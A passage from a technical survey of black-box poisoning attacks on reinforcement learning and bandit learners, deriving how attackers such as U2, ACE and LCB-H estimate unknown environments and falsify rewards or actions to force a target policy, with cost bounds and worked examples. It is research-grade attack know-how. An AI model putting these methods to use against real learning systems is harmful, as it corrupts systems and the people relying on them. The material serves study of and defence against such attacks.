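A plug-in attack with no safety margin would fail whenever the estimate of $q$ came out too low, which happens about half the time however much data the attacker has. A margin of 0.05 covers underestimates of up to 0.121, because an error of 0.1 in $q$ changes the computed gain by 0.041. After $n$ visits the estimate has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Two standard deviations, or $1/\sqrt{n}$, shrink to 0.121 after about 70 visits. The attack then fails about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent after 30 visits.

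The margin $\epsilon$ in the original formula also gives some protection. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the same estimate of 0.3, the attacker subtracts 0.310, enough to make "stay" the better action. But the true margin is only 0.031, partly because the attacker has also misjudged how much time an agent that always goes would spend in X. This weakens the guarantee just as a wrongly scaled margin does.

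### How errors build up over time

In practice the attacker has to estimate every reward and transition probability, and errors in these affect the value of the target policy at every future step. For a fixed policy, let $R$ be the vector of expected rewards and $P$ the matrix of transition probabilities, with hats for the estimates. The true and estimated values satisfy $V = R + \gamma PV$ and $\hat V = \hat R + \gamma \hat P\hat V$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

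$$V - \hat V = (R - \hat R) + \gamma (P - \hat P)V + \gamma \hat P\,(V - \hat V).$$

The first two terms are the errors from a single step: a misjudged reward, and a misjudged next state weighted by what that state is worth. The last term is the value error one step later, discounted. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

$$V - \hat V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \hat P^t\left[(R-\hat R) + \gamma(P-\hat P)V\right].$$

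Jamieson presents the transition part of this identity in lecture notes for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning.

To turn the identity into a bound, suppose that no reward estimate is wrong by more than $\delta_R$, and that in each state the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most $\delta_T$. In the worst case the reward error recurs at every step and contributes $\delta_R(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \delta_R/(1-\gamma)$. The transition error sends at most $\delta_T/2$ of the probability to the wrong states. Two states can differ in value by up to $R_{\text{range}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\text{range}}$ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, and this error can recur at every step as well. Hence

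$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\delta_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta_T\,R_{\text{range}}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024) give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens it from 10 steps to 100, which multiplies the reward term by 10 and the transition term by about 110. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also treats reward errors as less serious than transition errors.

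The lemma bounds errors in individual values, but the attacker needs the difference between two values, where the errors partly cancel. Suppose the attacker knows $q$ but estimates the chance that "stay" leads to Y as 0.3 when it is 0.1. The target policy uses "stay" whenever the agent is in X, so the error compounds, making the estimate of $V(X)$ too high by 0.65 and the estimate of $Q(X,\text{go})$ too high by 0.56. The computed gain therefore falls by only 0.094, close to the 0.083 that an equally large error in $q$ produced.

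For this error, the simulation lemma gives a bound of 9 on the error in $V(X)$. Rewards in the example lie between 0.5 and 1, so every value lies between 5 and 10 and no error can exceed 5. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the way the standard proof counts misplaced probability. It adds a fresh error at each step, and after six steps of this size the total would exceed all the probability there is. They instead track the overlap between the true and estimated distributions over states, which is at least $(1-\delta_T/2)^t$ after $t$ steps. The resulting bound, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

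$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\delta_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta_T/2)}.$$

Scaled to the rewards in the example, Lobel and Parr's bound is 3.2. They construct a pair of environments that reach the bound exactly, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. But they show that the standard lemma is the best linear approximation to it when errors are small. An attacker with a lot of data, and so small errors, would gain little from the improved bound.

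The source of the data also matters. The survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the collected data, plus a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. This difference will often be large for an attacker who passively watches competent learners, because the attacker wants to evaluate a policy that those learners avoid.

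In episodes of fixed length without discounting, the estimation errors add up across steps. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the margin their method can certify at step $h$ is the intended margin minus twice the sum of the estimation errors from step $h$ to the second-to-last step. With ten steps and an error of 0.01 at each, the certified margin at the start of the episode is 0.18 below the intended one.

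### A deduction for every plausible environment

Since too small a deduction is far more costly than too large a one, a careful attacker errs on the high side. The U2 attack of Rakhsha and colleagues looks for deductions that would work in every environment in its confidence set $\mathcal M$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad
& \pi^\dagger \text{ is best by at least } \epsilon \text{ under } (\tilde R-\Delta,\ \tilde P) \quad \text{for all } (\tilde R,\tilde P)\in\mathcal M,\\
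& \Delta(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest single deduction. For each state and action, the attacker needs a deduction at least as large as the highest one that the known-environment formula gives anywhere in $\mathcal M$. U2 uses

$$\hat\Delta(s,a) = \left[\,Q^{\pi^\dagger}_{\text{high}}(s,a) - V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\text{low}}(s) + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}_{\text{low}}(s)}\,\right]^+ \quad\text{for } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s),$$

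where "high" and "low" mean the largest and smallest values over the confidence set. The attacker finds $V_{\text{low}}$ by robust policy evaluation: it starts with all values at zero and updates them repeatedly, each time choosing the least favourable rewards and transition probabilities that the data allow. Choosing the most favourable ones gives $Q_{\text{high}}$. For $\mu_{\text{low}}$, the attacker runs the same procedure on an artificial task that pays 1 for each step in $s$ and nothing elsewhere.

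If the attacker who saw nine arrivals in 30 attempts accepts a 10 per cent chance that the confidence sets fail at some point over 1,000 learners, U2's formula allows the true $q$ to lie up to $2.52/\sqrt{n}$ from the estimate after $n$ visits, or 0.46 after 30. The attacker must therefore allow for a $q$ of up to 0.76, so it subtracts 0.372 before adding any margin. This is 0.107 more than necessary, but the attack succeeds despite the bad estimate. Over 10,000 off-target steps, the excess adds up to about 1,070, compared with the failed attack's total of 155,000.

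The excess shrinks as data accumulate. If the estimate settles at the correct value of 0.5, the excess is 0.104 after 100 visits and 0.010 after 10,000. A small risk of failure remains, because the true environment may lie outside the confidence set.

U2's formula can also call for a larger reward change than the optimisation problem requires, because it takes the worst case for each quantity separately, and these worst cases may come from different environments. Suppose $q$ and all the rewards are known, but the chance that "stay" leads to Y could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. The largest gain from going in any single such environment is 0.294. U2 calculates $Q_{\text{high}}$ with a probability of 0.15 and $V_{\text{low}}$ with 0.05, which gives 0.618. If rewards have to stay above zero, the attacker can subtract at most 0.6 from "go", so U2's formula would rule out an attack that is possible.

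### How much the extra safety costs

Rakhsha and colleagues bound the excess for an attacker who works only from stored observations. For each state and action, it is at most

$$e(s,a) = 2e_Q + \frac{\epsilon}{\big[\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)-e_\mu\big]^+} - \frac{\epsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)},$$

with

$$e_Q = \frac{2u + 2\gamma R_{\text{range}}\,w}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N_{\min}}}, \qquad e_\mu = \frac{2\gamma w}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{N_{\min}}}.$$

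$N_{\min}$ is the visit count of the least-visited state-action pair. The numbers $u$ and $w$ set the width of the confidence set. After $N$ visits to a pair, its average reward should lie within $u/\sqrt N$ of the estimate, and the errors in its next-state probabilities should total at most $w/\sqrt N$. The square root comes from averaging independent observations, so halving the error takes four times as many visits. The factors of 2 on $u$ and $w$ appear because two environments in the set can lie on opposite sides of the estimate. The term $e_Q$ appears twice in the bound, once for $Q_{\text{high}}$ and once for $V_{\text{low}}$.

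The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ comes from the simulation lemma, which Rakhsha and colleagues take from Strehl and Littman (2008), *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. The version they state also divides the reward error by $(1-\gamma)^2$, although dividing by $1-\gamma$ is enough, and it omits the factor of one half on the transition error. The bound is still valid, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the reward part is ten times as large as it needs to be and the transition part twice as large. Only one factor of $1-\gamma$ remains in $e_\mu$ because $\mu$ equals $1-\gamma$ times the value of the artificial task. That task's rewards are known exactly, so $u$ does not appear in $e_\mu$.

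The terms with $\mu$ matter most for states that the agent rarely visits. If the agent's true share of time in a state is 0.01 and $e_\mu$ is 0.005, the bound on the margin term doubles from $100\epsilon$ to $200\epsilon$. If $e_\mu$ reaches the true share, the bound becomes infinite.

To see what $e_Q$ implies in the two-state example, count two actions in each state and take $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward range of 0.5, reward noise of $\sigma = 1$, $L = 1{,}000$ learners and a failure probability of $p = 0.1$. U2's formulas give

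$$u = \sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln(2SAL/p)} = \sqrt{2\ln 80{,}000} \approx 4.75,$$

$$w = \sqrt{2\ln(2SAL/p) + 2S\ln 2} \approx 5.04.$$

The numerator of $e_Q$ is then about 14.04. Dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2 = 0.01$ and doubling gives $2e_Q \approx 2{,}807/\sqrt{N_{\min}}$. This is at most 0.05 only if $\sqrt{N_{\min}}$ is at least about 56,100, which requires roughly 3.15 billion visits to every state-action pair.

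The earlier figure of 70 visits is how much data a plug-in attack needs to usually succeed when $q$ is the only unknown. Proving that the main part of the excess is at most 0.05 takes 3 billion visits. U2's deduction holds with far less data than that, provided that the true environment is in the confidence set. The table changes the assumptions step by step and keeps the permitted error or excess at 0.05.

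| What the attacker has to estimate | Standard of accuracy | Visits per state-action pair |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ only | Two standard deviations | About 70 |
| $q$ only | U2's confidence level | About 430 |
| All rewards and transition probabilities | Two standard deviations | About 4,700 |
| All rewards and transition probabilities | U2's robust deduction, if the estimates happen to be correct | About 5.3 million |
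| All rewards and transition probabilities | Worst-case bound from the standard simulation lemma | About 170 million |
| All rewards and transition probabilities | $2e_Q \le 0.05$ | About 3.15 billion |

Reward noise causes almost all of the rise from 70 to 4,700. Its standard deviation of 1 is twice the range of the average rewards, so learning a single reward to within 0.05 takes 1,600 visits even at two standard errors. The jump to 5.3 million comes partly from the stricter confidence level but mostly from treating the worst cases separately, which means assuming that all the errors go in the most harmful direction and never cancel. The last two figures also have to hold for any environment with the same reward range and discount factor, including ones much more sensitive to errors than this example.

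Because $e_Q$ contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the required number of visits grows with the horizon like $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than 10,000. Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, proved a better rate for a related problem. They showed that the samples needed to estimate the optimal action values grow like $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. Their result assumes a simulator that can produce samples for any state and action on request, but an attacker who watches or steers other people's learners doesn't have that control over the data.

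### When the attackability test gives the wrong answer

In a linear MDP, estimation error can also cause the attacker to misjudge whether a small amount of poisoning is enough for an attack to succeed. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used their attackability test, which classes an environment as attackable when its optimal margin $\epsilon^*$ is positive, to check how easily this happens. They generated artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, five actions, ten features and episodes of ten steps, and collected 100 in each of three groups: clearly attackable ($\epsilon^* > 0.1$), clearly robust ($\epsilon^* < -0.1$) and near the boundary (in between). They then added Gaussian noise separately to the reward weights, the transition probabilities and the features, and recorded how often the sign of $\epsilon^*$ changed. The table gives the share of correct classifications under reward noise.

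| Standard deviation of the noise | Clearly attackable | Near the boundary | Clearly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 60% | 100% |

Near the boundary, the test is only slightly better than chance at the largest noise level. With noise of 0.2 in each weight, the typical shift in a single reward can be as large as 0.2, twice the largest margin in that group. If the noise came from sampling, reducing it from 0.2 to 0.05 would take about 16 times as much data. The results for the other groups are better, but an attacker with only an estimate of $\epsilon^*$ cannot be sure which group its environment belongs to.

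Noise in the transition probabilities caused no sign changes. However, the experiment tested only the classification, not whether the resulting false rewards would work, so transition errors could still weaken the attack. In the two-state example, the target policy is enforceable whether $q$ is 0.3 or 0.5, so the classification would be right either way, but the deduction calculated for 0.3 fails when the true probability is 0.5.

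Noise in the features often changed the sign, even at low levels, though Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give no percentages. They attribute this to the features appearing directly in the test's constraints. The single-step task from the discussion of shared features shows how it can happen. In that task, the alternative action's reward was always the average of two target rewards that the attacker could not change, so the task was robust with $\epsilon^* = -0.3$. Suppose the task also has a third feature that is zero for every action, but the attacker wrongly estimates it as 0.2 for the alternative. By giving this feature a large negative weight, the attacker could apparently lower the alternative's reward from 0.5 to 0.195, just below the target reward of 0.2. The test would then class the task as attackable, although the new weight has no effect on any real reward.

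Feature errors can also make the test miss an attack that would work. The test requires the false weights to reproduce the reward of every target action that the policy can reach. With 20 states and only ten features, small errors can make ten of these requirements linearly independent, which fixes all ten weights and leaves the attacker nothing to change. Attackers face both problems when they have to learn the features from data, as they would in most robotics or video-game environments.

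## Black-box attacks with proved cost bounds

An unknown environment raises the attack cost, but proofs are still possible. The simplest concern bandits, which are environments with only one state. The agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, or arms, and each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average. Actions do not affect what happens next, so the attacker only has to learn each arm's average reward, not transition probabilities.

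### Estimating rewards during the attack

Let $R(a)$ be the average reward of arm $a$, and $a^\dagger$ the arm that the attacker wants the learner to pick. An attacker who knew the averages would subtract $R(a)-R(a^\dagger)$ plus a small margin from the reward whenever the learner picked an arm with a higher average than the target. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, prove that if the learner's regret grows like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, the total cost of this attack also grows like $\log T$. An attacker who doesn't know the averages could guess a constant and subtract it from the rewards of every other arm, but this works only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between any arm's average and the target's.

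The attacker can estimate the gaps, because it sees each true reward before altering it. It keeps a running average for each arm, and after $n$ picks the average should lie within

$$b(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2 A n^2}{3p}}$$

of the truth. Here $\sigma$ is the noise level of the rewards, $A$ is the number of arms, and $p$ limits the chance that any average ever breaks its bound. The bound holds in all rounds at once, so the attacker can safely use it at any time.

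Jun and colleagues apply this to two known learners. An ε-greedy learner usually picks the arm with the highest average reward so far and occasionally picks at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average and picks the arm with the highest total. Both rely on averages of past rewards, which the attacker can compute exactly because it delivered them. Whenever the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts enough from the reward to push that arm's recorded average at least $2b(n)$ below the target arm's, where $n$ is the number of times the target has been picked. This margin includes one $b(n)$ in case the target's average is currently too high and another in case it later falls too low. Against UCB, the attacker lowers the non-target arm's average by a further amount $c$.

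The attack's total cost grows like $\log T$ against UCB, and against ε-greedy if its exploration rate falls like $1/t$. Under the attack, UCB picks each non-target arm at most $2 + 9(\sigma/c)^2\ln T$ times, which is 147 times in ten million rounds if $c=\sigma$. In a two-armed simulation of that length, the learner picked the target in all but two rounds with the attack and in 156 rounds without it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) later gave an attack on UCB with a cost of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ and the first lower bound on the cost.

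Jun and colleagues' attack may need to change a single reward by a very large amount, because that one change sometimes has to correct an average built up over many picks. Their analysis does not cover rewards confined to a fixed range.

### When the learner is also unknown

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the learner's algorithm. When the learner picks a non-target arm $a$, their attack, ACE, subtracts

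$$\left[\big(\hat R(a) + b(n_a)\big) - \big(\hat R(a^\dagger) - b(n_{a^\dagger})\big)\right]^+,$$

where $\hat R$ is the running average and $n_a$ the number of times the learner has picked arm $a$. This is the highest plausible reward for the chosen arm minus the lowest plausible reward for the target, the same precaution that U2 takes with $Q_{\text{high}}$ and $V_{\text{low}}$.

Suppose the target arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and the only other arm has a mean reward of 0.6, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.05$. If the estimates are correct, ACE subtracts 0.725 after one pick of each arm, and 0.160 after 100 picks of the other arm and 10,000 of the target. Anything above 0.1 would be enough, but the attacker subtracts the largest excess only a few times.

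Liu and Shroff's theorem concerns learners whose regret grows like $\log T$ with probability at least $1-p$. With probability at least $1-2p$, ACE makes such a learner pick the target in all but $o(T)$ rounds, at a total cost of order

$$\sum_{a\neq a^\dagger}\left([R(a)-R(a^\dagger)]^+ + 4b(1)\right)\log T.$$

The $4b(1)$ term is the attack cost added by having to estimate. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, ACE's attack cost was slightly higher than that of Jun and colleagues' attack when the learner was ε-greedy and much higher when it was UCB, so not knowing the learner also adds to the attack cost.

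The theorem requires more of the learner than an ordinary logarithmic regret bound. Liu and Shroff define regret for arms whose average rewards stay fixed, but ACE's deductions shrink as its estimates improve. The learner therefore faces drifting rewards, and the target's lead over the other arms can shrink towards zero. An attacker who relies on the theorem must also assume that the learner can handle this drift. Adding a small fixed amount to every deduction would at least keep the lead from vanishing.

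Some learners have guarantees even when rewards change arbitrarily from round to round, a setting called adversarial bandits. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attack with total cost $o(T)$ can make any no-regret learner in this setting pick the target in all but $o(T)$ rounds. It also proves a matching lower bound on the cost for attackers who don't know the learner.

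The attacker's timing also matters. In ACE and in the attacks by Jun and colleagues, the attacker sees which arm the learner has picked before changing the reward. Both papers contrast this with work by Lykouris and colleagues, where the attacker must fix its changes to all the arms before the learner chooses. A suitably designed learner can resist the attack in that setting.

### How U2 switches from exploring to attacking

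In a bandit, the attacker gets data about an arm exactly when it needs to falsify that arm's reward. With several states, the attacker also needs data about what happens after an action. To set the deduction for "go" in the two-state example, it has to know the value of Y and how often each action leads there. A learner that has settled into one part of a larger environment may provide little data about the rest.

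U2 therefore collects its data first, using the earliest learners in its series of $L$ only for exploration. The attacker replaces each of their rewards with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. No action is then better than another, so an accurate learner has to try them all to rule out a difference.

After each learner finishes its $T$ steps, the attacker updates its confidence set and checks whether, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

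$$2\hat e_Q + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}_{\text{low}}(s)} - \frac{\epsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}_{\text{low}}(s) + e_\mu} \le m.$$

The first term limits the error in the estimated values, and the two fractions limit the error in the margin term. $\hat e_Q$ is the earlier $e_Q$ with a cautious estimate in place of the true reward range, so the attacker can calculate everything from its data. Once the condition holds for every pair, and if the true environment is in the confidence set, no deduction exceeds the smallest sufficient one by more than $m$, which the attacker chooses beforehand. A smaller $m$ keeps the deductions in the later attack closer to that minimum but makes the exploration longer.

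The attacker then computes the deductions once and applies them to all the remaining learners. The switch always comes between two learners, so each learner in the second stage trains on a single false reward function throughout, and the drift that complicates ACE's theorem doesn't arise.

### The cost theorem for U2

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-4p$, the average cost of the whole attack is at most

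$$\underbrace{\frac{k_0}{L}\left(\lVert R\rVert_\infty + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2k_0T}{p}} + 1 + \lambda\right)}_{\text{exploration}} + \underbrace{\left(\lVert\Delta^*\rVert_\infty + \lambda + m\right)\frac{\mathrm{SubOpt}(T,\epsilon,p/L)}{T}}_{\text{attack}}.$$

Exploration uses at most $k_0$ learners. The bracket after $k_0/L$ bounds the cost per step during exploration, accounting for the size of the true reward, its noise, the coin flip and the penalty $\lambda$ for leaving the target policy. Since $k_0$ grows only like $\log L$, the exploration term shrinks towards zero as the sequence of learners gets longer.

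In the attack term, $\mathrm{SubOpt}$ is an upper bound on the number of suboptimal steps that each learner takes. If this bound grows more slowly than $T$, the attack term also shrinks towards zero. The term is the same as for an attacker who knows the environment, except for the added $m$.

The $4p$ bounds the total probability of four failures, each with probability at most $p$. The true environment may fall outside the confidence set, the exploration may need more than $k_0$ learners, the reward noise may be unusually large, or some learner may take more suboptimal steps than expected.

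The theorem makes several demands:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, because the attacker needs enough visits to every pair.
- Every policy visits every state. The smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state is $\mu_{\min}$, and the required data grow quickly as it falls.
- The attacker controls the rewards of many successive learners. An attacker with only one learner to poison would use it up on exploration.
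- The learners are accurate. With probability at least $1-\beta$, each must finish with a policy whose score is within $\alpha$ of the best, where $\alpha < \mu_{\min}/(2\sqrt2)$ and $\beta < 1/(8SA)$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions.

Accuracy matters because it forces the learners to explore. A learner that had hardly tried an action could not tell whether that action gave slightly more or less reward than the others, so it would often choose wrongly if the rewards differed.

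### What U2's constants mean in practice

The proof gives a number of visits to each state-action pair, $N_0$, that is always sufficient. Its square root is the largest of three quantities:

$$\frac{2u}{R_{\text{range}}}, \qquad \frac{8\,(u+2\gamma w R_{\text{range}})}{m\,(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \frac{2\gamma w}{(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{\min}}\left(1+\frac{6\epsilon}{m\,\mu_{\min}}\right).$$

The two-state example uses $m = 0.05$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the earlier values $u \approx 4.75$ and $w \approx 5.04$, which assume 1,000 learners and $p = 0.1$. An agent that always stays spends about 8 per cent of its time in Y, so $\mu_{\min}$ is close to 0.1. Using 0.1, the squares of the three quantities are about 361, 22 billion and 12 billion, so $N_0$ is about $2.2\times10^{10}$.

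The attacker would probably stop sooner, because the proof splits $m$ into two halves and allows the estimated reward range to be twice the true one, both of which inflate $N_0$. With the same figures, the stopping condition holds after about 5.5 billion visits to each of the four pairs, or at least 22 billion steps in total. If the reward noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, replacing a reward with a coin flip changes it by about 0.9 on average, so the total cost of exploration is about 20 billion. In the earlier calculation, poisoning one learner for a million steps with full knowledge of the environment cost 4,100, so the exploration costs as much as poisoning nearly five million learners.

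The number of learners depends on how accurate they are. The limit in the theorem is

$$k_0 = 8\ln\frac1p + \frac{4\alpha^2N_0}{\mu_{\min}^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(16SA) + 1.34\,\ell}{0.02\,\ell^2}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{1}{8SA\beta}.$$

In the example, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.035 and $\beta$ below about 0.031. The table uses $\beta = 0.001$.

| Accuracy of each learner, $\alpha$ | Limit on the number of exploring learners, $k_0$ |
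|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 billion |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 million |
| 0.000001 | About 350 |

Only the last row fits within a sequence of 1,000 learners. The other rows need longer sequences, which would require wider confidence sets and raise the figures in those rows by a factor of up to about three. The number of learners is manageable when each is accurate to one part in a million, but to be that accurate, each learner has to try every action hundreds of millions of times.

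A fast simulator can run billions of steps in a two-state environment, but a shopping platform with real customers can't, and its environment would be far larger. The attacker could accept a larger $m$, since the required data fall roughly in proportion to $1/m^2$. With $m = 0.5$, about 60 million visits per pair would be enough. The attacker could also stop before the condition holds and accept deductions that may be much larger than necessary.

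The theorem shows that the average cost can approach zero in the long run, but not that it is low for a realistic number of learners. Rakhsha and colleagues give proofs for U2 but no simulations, so there is no measurement of how far the actual cost falls below the bound. They suggest that a better attack might mix exploring and attacking, treating each learner as one round of a bandit problem and each false reward function as an arm.

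### Learning while changing actions

LCB-H, the action-poisoning attack of Liu and Lai, combines estimation and attack. Its forerunner in bandits, *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020), shows that an attacker who swaps arms without knowing their average rewards can steer UCB at a cost that grows like $\log T$.

LCB-H attacks a learner that trains in episodes of $H$ steps. When the learner deviates from the target policy, the attacker wants to replace its action with the worst one available, the one with the lowest $Q^{\pi^\dagger}$, so that every alternative looks worse than the target action.

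An attacker who knew the environment could do this every time. In an unknown environment, the attacker has to discover which action is worst, and LCB-H handles each step as follows:

1. If the learner chooses the target action, the attacker lets it through.
2. If not, then with probability $1/H$ the attacker substitutes the non-target action with the lowest lower confidence bound on its value. Actions with little data have wide bounds, so the attacker tries them until it has good reason to stop.
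3. Otherwise, with probability $1-1/H$, it substitutes the target action.
4. At the end of the episode, it works backwards through the steps and updates its estimates of $Q^{\pi^\dagger}$ for the actions that the environment actually carried out.

To estimate $Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)$, the attacker needs episodes in which action $a$ is followed by the target policy, and it gets them by substituting the target action most of the time. It weights episodes by importance sampling. An episode in which the attacker later substitutes another non-target action has weight zero. To compensate, each later substitution of the target action multiplies the episode's weight by $H/(H-1)$.

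With ten steps per episode, at most nine remain after the first, so the weight is at most $(10/9)^9 \approx 2.6$. If the attacker chose between steps 2 and 3 with a fair coin, the weight could reach $2^9 = 512$, and the estimates would vary widely.

The lower confidence bound at step $h$, after $N$ trials of an action in a state, is the estimated value minus

$$\big(e(H-h)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2SAT/p)}{N}},$$

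where $e \approx 2.718$ is the limit on the weights and $T$ is now the total number of steps over all episodes. The attacker never needs to know exactly how bad the worst action is. It only has to find an action that is bad enough, whereas U2 has to calculate an amount to subtract.

### What LCB-H can enforce

LCB-H requires that, in every state and at every step, some action is worse than the target action when the agent follows the target policy afterwards. The two-state example fails this requirement in X, where staying is worth 5.413 and going once is worth 5.678. The target action, "stay", is already the worst available, so LCB-H has nothing worse to substitute for "go". U2 can still enforce "stay" by lowering the reward for "go".

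Suppose X had a third action, "wait", that gave a reward of 0.2 and left the agent in X. Waiting once would be worth $0.2 + 0.9\times5.413 \approx 5.072$, which is 0.341 less than staying. An attacker that always replaced "go" with "wait" would make going look 0.341 worse than staying. If it used "wait" only a tenth of the time, as LCB-H would with ten-step episodes, the difference would be 0.034, and the learner would take longer to stop choosing "go".

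This smaller difference appears in the theorem as an extra factor of $H$. Let $g$ be the smallest gap, over all states and steps, between the target action and the worst action, and let $\mathcal R$ bound the learner's dynamic regret, a stricter kind of regret discussed below. With probability at least $1-4p$, the number of actions that the attacker changes is at most the number of off-target steps, which in turn is at most

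$$\frac{H}{g}\left(\mathcal R + 2H^2\sqrt{\mathcal R\ln(1/p)}\right) + \frac{307\,SAH^4\ln(2SAT/p)}{g^2}.$$

The first part is $H$ times the bound for an attacker who knows the environment and always substitutes the worst action, and the second part is the cost of finding that action. If the dynamic regret grows like $\log T$, the whole bound also grows like $\log T$.

The theorem requires the learner to have low dynamic regret, which compares it with the best policy for each episode. This is harder to achieve than low ordinary regret, which compares it with one fixed policy. Ordinary regret is not enough because the attacker changes its substitute actions as it learns, so the environment the learner sees changes between episodes. Early on, the attacker may even substitute an action that is better than the target action. Many standard learners have proofs only for a fixed environment, so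 the theorem's guarantee for them is conditional on their dynamic regret being low.

Liu and Lai close this gap for one learner, UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus to uncertain values. They prove directly that attacking it requires changing only a logarithmic number of actions. The bound includes a factor of $H^{10}$, which is ten billion for episodes of ten steps.

### LCB-H in simulation

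Liu and Lai tested the attack on UCB-H and two similar learners, UCB-B and UCBVI-CH. In one environment, ten states formed a ring, and the agent could stay put or move one or two places in either direction. Moves sometimes failed and sent the agent to a random nearby state. Liu and Lai chose the target policy at random after excluding the worst actions. Each run lasted a billion episodes of ten steps and took about 20 hours on one processor core.

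The numbers of changed actions and off-target steps grew like $\log T$ for all three learners. LCB-H did nearly as well as an attacker who knew the environment and used the worst action with the same probability of $1/H$. The results were similar in a grid world with obstacles and a rewarding shortcut, where the target policy reached the goal without the shortcut.

These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. Average rewards in the ring ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so the gap between two actions at the last step of an episode, and therefore $g$, could be at most 0.6. Even with $g = 0.6$, the second part of the bound is at least 11.8 billion off-target steps. The experiment had only 10 billion steps, so the bound would hold even if every step were off-target.

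### Paying for exploration

ACE, U2 and LCB-H all have cost bounds in environments that the attacker does not know at the start, but they obtain their data in different ways.

| | ACE | U2 | LCB-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Rewards | Rewards | Actions |
| What it estimates | Average reward of each arm | Every reward and transition probability | Action values of the target policy |
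| When it explores | During the attack | Before the attack, on separate learners | During the attack |
| Price of exploration | Larger deductions at first | All the rewards of the exploring learners | More off-target steps while it looks for the worst action |
| Main condition on the environment or target | Only one state | Every policy visits every state | The target action is never the worst |
| Main condition on the learner | Logarithmic regret, even when rewards drift | High accuracy and few suboptimal steps | Low dynamic regret; a separate proof covers UCB-H |

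LCB-H needs no separate first stage because the attacker can change the learner's actions. When the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker can try a doubtful action and then mostly follow the target policy for the rest of the episode. It collects data in the states the learner visits, so it doesn't need every policy to visit every state, and it can attack a single learner. U2 can only alter rewards, so it has to give the learners a reason to explore, but it can enforce target policies that LCB-H cannot.

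The costs are not comparable, because U2's bound adds up changes to rewards while LCB-H's counts changed actions. Both attacks keep separate estimates for each state and action, which becomes impossible when there are too many states to visit individually. Liu and Lai expect their idea to carry over to learners that generalise between states, but their proofs do not cover such learners.

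## The 2026 two-stage attack on linear environments

In a linear MDP, the rewards at each step depend on only $d$ weights, however many states there are, so the attacker doesn't have to estimate every state and action separately. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2022) had already used this structure in bandits. It showed that the geometry of the arms' features determines whether an attacker can reach its goal, and proposed a two-stage attack on LinUCB, a standard learner for linear bandits.

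Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage black-box attack on linear MDPs with many steps. The attack is a secondary part of their work, and they don't mention it in the abstract. The attacker knows the features and the number of states $S$, but not the reward weights or the transition probabilities. The attacker faces a single learner, UCRL-VTR, which learns a model of the environment and acts on the most favourable version consistent with its data. All rewards, true and false, must lie between 0 and 1.

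### Stage 1: steering towards the target policy

The attacker starts with a certified support, a set of states $\mathcal C_h$ for each step $h$ of an episode. Every episode must begin in $\mathcal C_1$, and every action in $\mathcal C_h$ must lead to a state in $\mathcal C_{h+1}$. The attacker then checks whether any weights would favour the target action in all of these states:

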